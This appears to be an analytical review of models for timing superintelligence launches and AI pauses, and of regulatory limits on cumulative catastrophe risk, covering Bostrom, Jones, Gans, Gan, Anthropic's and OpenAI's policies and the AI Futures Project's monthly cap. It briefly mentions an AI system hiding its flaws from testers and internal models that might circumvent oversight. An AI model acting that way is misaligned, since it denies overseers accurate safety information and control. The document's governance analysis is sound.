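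In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes a minimalist model, proposed by Binder in 2021, that aims to maximise humanity's chance of survival. Each year without superintelligence carries a background risk b of extinction from other causes. Launching superintelligence carries a one-off risk r, which falls as safety research advances, and a successful launch ends the danger.

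The chance of success is the chance of surviving until the launch times 1 − r. Another year of waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. If r falls at a proportional rate k, waiting is worthwhile as long as

k × r > b × (1 − r)

The left side is how much a year of research reduces the launch risk, and the right side is how much a year of background danger reduces the chance of success. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, at r = b/(k + b).

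Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current value each year (k = 0.105), and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. At first, waiting a year removes about two percentage points of launch risk, while the background risk adds less than a tenth of a point to the total. The reduction shrinks as the system gets safer, and after 29 years, when the launch risk is 0.94 percent, it no longer exceeds the added background risk. Launching then gives a total risk of 3.8 percent, including the background risk from those 29 years, compared with 20 percent for an immediate launch.

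Gan's condition for a short pause has the same form, except that the risk of waiting comes from operating current AI systems. If safety research achieves nothing, k is zero and the formula gives r = 1. Humanity should then launch the system however dangerous it is, because a constant background risk would eventually cause extinction anyway.

### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom compares humanity's choice about superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but the disease could kill the patient during too long a wait for a better surgeon. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette is safe.

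He aims to maximise the remaining years of life of people now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, a launch with risk x is worthwhile when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which means x is below about 97 percent.

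The option of waiting lowers this threshold a great deal. Bostrom's safety-progress parameter is the percentage by which the launch risk falls each year. The best policy follows from the same reasoning as in Binder's model, but the cost of waiting is now the ordinary death rate, m₀ = 1/40 a year, which drops to m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

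(m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months |

The best time to launch is early if safety progress is very slow or very fast, and latest if progress is somewhere in between. Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent. If safety research cuts that risk by 1 percent a year, waiting a year improves the odds of a successful launch by half a percentage point. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting does more harm than good. If research cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, waiting is very valuable, but researchers soon finish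 most of the work, so the wait is short.

The later models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* let the rate of safety progress vary. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. In one scenario, risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. A launch risk that starts at 20 percent would drop to about 10.5 percent after 1.3 years, and the best policy is to launch then. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months, and if it starts at 80 percent, the best pause is 6.3 years.

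Bostrom therefore advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress. Having the real system to study may help much less if it can hide its flaws from testers, as Yudkowsky fears.

Bostrom also considers a developer who doesn't know the launch risk and learns about it from periodic tests, and so needs a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed launch date. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a scenario with faster progress in the middle years, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, because the developer no longer delays systems that look safe.

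### Objections to counting only people now alive

Bostrom restricts the analysis to existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He acknowledges that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk, as he argued in 2003. Leaving out future people is the most important objection to using his numbers as a guide to policy. Existing people have a lot to gain from a gamble because they will all die eventually without new medicine, but humanity as a whole does not have a 40-year life expectancy.

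A single launch date imposes the same risk on everyone alive, but even existing people differ widely from the average in how much risk they should accept. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch. By his formula, with safety progress of 10 percent a year, someone with ten years left should accept a launch risk of 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 percent.

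The results also depend on a very large gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk threshold for launching now rather than never would be 33 percent instead of 97 percent. People may care less about distant years, too. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3 percent annually, the best response to a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

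He doesn't claim that his models settle whether governments should impose a pause. Such a pause could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more, or it could become a permanent ban. He finds a pause by a leading developer more attractive, because it ends when a competitor catches up, but present leads are only a few months.

### Growth in exchange for a chance of extinction

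Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth. Using AI for T years makes consumption grow at rate g but carries a constant hazard δ of extinction. Nobody learns anything that would lower the hazard. The stopping condition follows in four steps:

1. After T years, consumption per person is c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT).
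2. The planner maximises e^(−δT) × u(c), where u(c) is the utility of consuming c and death counts as zero.
3. A little more use costs utility at the rate δ × u(c) and adds it at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption.
4. The planner stops when the two are equal, which gives u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side of the last equation is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American today, assuming a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, g/δ is 10, so society should use AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

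How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today's, so consumption has to grow 55-fold to raise the value to 10. If γ is 2, the value is 7c − 1, and a 57 percent increase in consumption is enough.

In Jones's second model, society chooses once whether to adopt AI, and all of the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. The last two columns show the highest risk worth accepting in this model.

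| γ | Years of AI use at a 1% hazard | Total risk accepted | One-off risk accepted for 10% growth | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (1.01 in the last two columns) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At a hazard of 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5, below the present value of a year of life, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones says that his hazard rates are "completely made up", and when γ is 1, doubling the rate to 2 percent changes the best duration from 40 years to zero. The model is therefore more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for choosing a duration.

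When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, and even infinite consumption is not worth much risk. With γ at 2, Jones finds that society should accept at most a 7.1 percent risk for it. Longer lives raise the accepted risk far more, because they offset the risk of death directly. In the table, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Someone who cared only about expected years of life would accept up to a 50 percent risk for that increase.

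Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, as does Bostrom's calculation. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would justify more caution. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that a planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI if utility has an upper limit and nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero.

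Jones also points out that safety research could make delay worthwhile. Houlden (2024), in a forum post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, extends Jones's model to include pauses. The original code for the optimal pauses contained an error. In the corrected version, from August 2025, pausing is best in some cases.

### Learning from time and learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study harms that are serious but not fatal to civilization, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Their planner maximises the value of output minus damages by choosing when each sector of the economy should adopt the new technology. In their example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of leading to a disaster. If so, the disaster arrives at a rate of 5 percent a year, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. When it arrives, half of the sectors using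 the technology cannot switch back.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a disaster is still to come therefore falls with each year that passes without one, from 20 percent at the start to 8.4 percent after 20 years and 3.3 percent after 40. The planner adopts the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds the others as this probability falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

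In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that promises faster growth should sometimes be adopted more slowly. They assume that damages grow with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes an irreversible mistake more harmful. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a few years' delay matters little. By their formula, a sector with potential damages of three times its output should switch after about 35 years in the slower-growth case and 48 in the faster one. If damages are smaller than the sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

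Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that this case for delay depends on "lab learning", his term for learning that comes with time alone. Some harms may appear only in real use. For instance, laboratory tests might not show how a social media algorithm changes people's behaviour over several years.

In Gans's two-period model, AI has a benefit b and causes damage d with probability μ. The more widely people use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the damage before the second. Suppose the damage is three times the benefit, and the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if μ is below 33 percent. If people learn from use and can stop using AI, the limit rises to 49 percent. Gans's draft prints a formula that gives a higher limit, but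 his derivation leads to this one. If μ is 40 percent, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2b, but the chance to continue only if AI proves harmless is worth 0.54b.

If adoption is irreversible, people who have already adopted AI can't act on what is learned from its use. Gans's equations then put the best first-period adoption at 78 percent for a μ of 25 percent, compared with 100 percent without learning, and at 44 percent for a μ of 36 percent, compared with zero. Learning from use therefore makes the optimist more careful and gives the pessimist a reason to try AI on a limited scale. With lab learning, the optimist should delay all adoption if the laboratory has more than a 56 percent chance of finding the damage.

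Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose an intermediate policy. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a sandbox trial. If it chooses the trial, it uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

Gans's argument doesn't carry over directly to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. It could still apply to near misses, if people can learn enough from them about the failures they wouldn't survive. Wider use would then produce useful information, but also more opportunities for catastrophe.

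### Why the answers differ

Binder's and Bostrom's models can give very different answers even with the same launch risk, which is 20 percent in this table.

| Objective | Assumptions about the alternative and the reward | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if it falls 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity survives | Background extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 29 years | 79 years |
| Humanity survives | Background extinction risk of 1% a year | 7.9 years | None |
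| People now alive live longer | 40 years left; success adds 20 years | 10.8 years | None |
| People now alive live longer | 40 years left; success gives 1,400 years | 8 months | None |

The best wait shrinks from decades in the first row, where the concern is humanity's survival, to months in the last, where the concern is the lifespans of existing people. But someone who cares only about humanity's survival would also launch much sooner if other dangers were ten times as high.

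Caring more about future people can either lower or raise the risk a planner accepts. Jones finds that giving the future much more weight lowers the accepted risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings infinite consumption but no gains in health (with γ at 2). If AI also halves the death rate, the accepted risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. This model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, and a planner who could wait for a safer version would accept much less risk.

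Bostrom and Gan disagree on when to pause, largely because they make different assumptions about safety research. Bostrom favours pausing after developers reach the new capability, because he expects safety research to be most productive then. In Gan's model, an early pause is better, because current systems are less dangerous to operate and safety knowledge gained early can protect every later system. Which timing is better depends on how much access to stronger systems improves safety research, and on how dangerous those systems are while people study them.

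The delays in Acemoglu and Lensman's example are as long as 40 to 60 years partly because their model counts the economic growth lost by waiting but not the deaths that cures found by AI could have prevented.

Binder's and Bostrom's models also assume that a successful launch ends the danger from AI. If a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction remained afterwards, the acceptable launch risk under Bostrom's formula would fall from 19 to 11 percent (with safety progress of 10 percent a year). With an initial launch risk of 20 percent, the best wait would then be 5.7 years instead of eight months.

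## Limits on risk per month and per release

Company policies mostly address whether a particular model is safe enough to release. The total risk also depends on how many models there are and how long they run, so choosing a good launch date for one system does not limit the risk from later systems. A government that wants to limit the total risk needs a rule that covers more than one release.

### Approving one model at a time

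*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Suppose a regulator accepts any safety case that shows a risk of at most 0.5 percent per release. With seven new leading models a year, the total risk could reach 3.4 percent a year and 50 percent over twenty years without anyone breaking the rule. A company could also split a large advance with a 2 percent risk, which would exceed the limit, into four updates at 0.5 percent each, which would all pass.

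A developer may argue instead that a new model adds little to the danger from models people already have. This test of *marginal risk* lets the baseline rise gradually. If each new leading model is allowed to be 10 percent more dangerous than the last, the danger can be five times as high after 17 such models and 117 times as high after 50.

The marginal test also fails when several models are equally dangerous. Suppose terrorists could use any one of five models to help them build a weapon, and the overall chance that they succeed is 5 percent. Withdrawing one model leaves the chance at 5 percent, so each developer can truthfully claim that its model adds no risk.

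Comparing each model with a fixed baseline prevents risk from creeping up across releases. For the CB-2 weapons threshold, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With that baseline, a model released in 2027 can't pass the test merely because the models of 2026 were nearly as dangerous.

### What companies have committed to

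Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite, replaced it on 24 February 2026. The old policy limited the absolute risk from the company's own models, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers, and that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company therefore separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It has since clarified that it remains free to pause.

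In the rewrite, Anthropic gave up a limit on its own models but began to publish risk reports that cover all its deployed models together. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company intends to disclose absolute risk even when a model adds little marginal risk, which would expose the case of the five equally dangerous models. But each report describes the risk at one time, in ratings too vague to combine into a cumulative total. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the greater transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own claims, and worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

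OpenAI's published process also assesses risk one model at a time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The risk assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal models that might circumvent oversight. In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. This would move the check earlier, to a stage when accidents can already happen, but it would limit cumulative risk only if someone also limited the number of training runs or the sum of their risks.

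Audits alone may not slow AI labs down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the White House Accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In his model, three competing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Requiring each lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the risk to 54 percent. A common limit on capability research, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, lowers it to 4 percent and stretches takeoff to 69 months. Each lab in the model bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, so it has little reason to choose the slower pace on its own.

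### A monthly cap set by outside assessors

The AI Futures Project proposes a direct limit on the existential risk from a company's operations. The government would appoint several outside assessors with the same access as employees. Each would estimate the risk over a specific future period, and a weighted average of the estimates would have to stay below a cap, such as 1 percent a month.

The cap applies to each company, so the total depends on how many there are.

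| Companies, each at 1% a month | Total risk after 12 months | After 18 months | After 30 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 17% | 26% |
| 3 | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 78% |

The group derives the 1 percent from its takeoff example, in which regulation lowers the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk per month, their combined risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months. If regulation stretched an 18-month takeoff to 30 months, each company's average monthly risk would have to be nearer 0.6 percent to keep the total at 40 percent. The group expects less risk early in takeoff than late, so it would set the maximum for any one month above the average.

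A 1 percent monthly limit is extremely permissive by the standards of other industries, as the group acknowledges. It works out to about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, and the failure could end humanity rather than destroy one aircraft. The group chose the figure as one that a country might achieve if it regulated alone while facing a competitor, and would tighten it if China regulated too. Even 1 percent could be hard to meet during rapid progress. Companies might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and internal rules that make staff follow those plans.

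The group considered simpler rules, such as requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Auditors could check these shares more easily than a risk estimate. But the group expects fixed shares to add most of their delay at low capability levels, and it would prefer to slow down late in takeoff. A risk cap also encourages safer designs and lets a company advance quickly when it has a strong safety case.

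The AI Futures Project lists several weaknesses:

- Competent assessors would have to exist, and the government would have to give their estimates real weight.
- Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe.
- A government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it dislikes.
- A company could keep its risk low from month to month while neglecting research that pays off only years later.
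- A monthly estimate may leave out harm done through others, for example when a competitor steals or copies a model.

### Keeping a cap and a deadline together

A government that fears a foreign competitor may promise both a cap on risk and a limit on delay. Gan asks when it can keep both. His cap is a monthly hazard of 0.0492 for the industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. No capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, so an 18-month takeoff can last at most 30 months.

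In the model of capability and safety knowledge described earlier, the minimum time follows in four steps:

1. Without safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap.
2. Safety research must therefore cut that hazard about 57-fold, which takes 5.8 halvings.
3. With all computing power devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
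4. If research is less productive, the time grows in proportion. It exceeds 30 months when productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value.

Below 0.57, the lab cannot keep both promises under any rule, whatever the order of its work. This calculation is optimistic because it sets aside no computing power for developing the models and ignores the hazard of advancing to the last one.

Gan also constructs a policy that lets the lab keep both promises if research is productive enough. In *learn-then-replay*, the lab stops capability research for a year and puts everything into safety. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original development path, a year late, with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent. The rest goes to safety until takeoff ends.

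| Lowest productivity the government can't rule out, relative to the fitted value | What Gan finds |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.57 | No rule keeps both promises |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown |
| 0.69 | Learn-then-replay works and costs 13% of five-year services |
| 1 | A version with 7.5 months of learning works and costs 4.1% |

At a productivity of 0.69, the year-long version leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed with the fitted productivity. Customers lose out early, receiving nothing for 30 months, but the loss over five years is only 13 percent because services are much larger by the end.

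These figures all depend on assumed inputs, including the AI Futures Project's judgment that the lead over a competitor allows about a year of delay. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent and the cap stayed the same, the final hazard would have to fall only about 12-fold, and the productivity limit would drop from 0.57 to about 0.35. But learn-then-replay needs more than the fitted productivity if half of what the lab learns early stops working on later models.

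A government could also keep the cap and drop the deadline. Gan's version of this rule slows development just enough to stay below the cap. The delay is 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that and 52 months at a quarter, so a government that adopts a cap without knowing the productivity doesn't know how long the delay will be.

### A budget for the total

A monthly cap on risk can still allow a high total risk. Under Gan's cap, the risk over 30 months could reach 1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30), or 77 percent, slightly more than the 75 percent he assumes for full speed with no cap. The policies he simulates have a much lower total risk because their hazard stays far below the cap in most months, but the cap doesn't require that. He notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would bound the probability directly.

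The table compares three rules for an industry of three companies that use all the risk allowed.

| Rule | Total risk after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years | For ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% a month for each company | 30% | 84% | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same in the first year, then half as much hazard each year | 30% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| Lifetime budget of 10% | At most 10% | At most 10% | At most 10% | At most 10% |

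The declining cap in the second row has the form that Hellman suggested for nuclear war. If the cap halves every year, three companies would each have to start at about 0.15 percent a month to keep their combined risk for all time to 10 percent. At 1 percent a month each, they would reach 10 percent in three and a half months.

The two kinds of limit also treat a short, dangerous step differently. Suppose one plan carries a 5 percent risk in its first month and almost none afterwards, while another carries 1 percent a month for three years. A monthly cap of 1 percent forbids the first plan and allows the second, although the second has a total risk of 30 percent. A budget favours the first. If AI is mainly a step hazard, a monthly cap could push companies towards the more dangerous plan.

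A lifetime budget would be hard to enforce for long. Existing models remain dangerous while people use them, so the government would have to reserve part of the budget for operating them or be ready to switch them off. Companies sharing one budget would have reason to use it up before their competitors did.

Surviving a risky year also weakens the commitment to the budget. Once the year has passed safely, its risk no longer affects anyone's prospects, so a new government will be tempted to start the budget over. Each reset could look reasonable, but repeated resets would recreate the problem the budget was meant to solve.

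### Who could measure the risk

Assessors could not check their risk estimates by counting catastrophes. By the rule of three, it would take 300 company-months without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that a company's risk is below 1 percent a month. Three companies would need more than eight years to accumulate that record, and their models would change many times in that period.

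Assessors could instead use probabilistic risk assessment, the step-by-step method that Hellman applied to nuclear war. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to produce absolute estimates of the combined risk from an AI system. A model may itself discover ways to fail that its designers never considered, so the paper recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities for unprecedented events.

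Such bands are too wide to enforce a 1 percent cap. If assessors can say only that each company's risk is between 0.1 and 1 percent a month, the total for three companies is between 3.5 and 30 percent a year. In the next band, from 1 to 10 percent a month, the total is between 30 and 98 percent. The bands could still help a government recognise a company that is far over the limit.

Averaging several assessors' estimates doesn't remove the uncertainty. If three equally weighted assessors estimate 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent, the average is 1.9 percent, which puts the company over the cap even though two of the three estimates are well below it. The result depends almost entirely on the highest estimate, so the company would have good reason to concentrate its pressure on the assessor who gave it.

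Published estimates by prominent people give assessors little to work with. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent, and that Dario Amodei has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". The estimates concern different outcomes, and nobody can convert them into a monthly rate without a stated period. Axios adds that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that METR's outside assessment, which it cites as a precedent, contains no quantitative estimates.

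### When restraint ends

Computing power can keep growing during a pause, so development may be much faster after the pause than before it. In Gan's model, this growth doubles research speed every year. His equations give the following results for a pause at the start of takeoff, after which the lab returns to its usual division of computing power.

| Length of pause | Research speed on restarting | Length of takeoff afterwards |
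| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Unchanged | 18 months |
| 1 year | 2 times | 11 months |
| 2 years | 4 times | 6.5 months |
| 5 years | 32 times | About 1 month |

A total risk of 10 percent, spread evenly over an 18-month takeoff, is about 0.6 percent a month, but after a five-year pause all of it would fall in a single month. A monthly cap that stayed in force after the pause would force developers to spread the work out again. The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China includes a long pause, and it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter either side from exploiting the stored computing power.

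The same growth can end an agreement early. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country that is six months behind and secretly resumes development during a joint pause. It needs 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years, although the gap in capability hasn't changed. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so inspectors must detect cheating sooner, which costs more. With the stakes and costs Gan assumes, both countries can gain from the agreement until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 32. If the two countries instead commit to equal safety research, and inspectors can verify it, the agreement can last until month 25.

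A cap in one country can raise the global risk if the other country keeps racing. In Gan's example, a cap on monthly risk lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader most at high capability levels, which gives the less careful follower time to catch up. A two-year joint pause with continued safety research lowers the global risk to 7 percent if the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger for both. If the other country must also complete its own takeoff, the risk is 79 percent.
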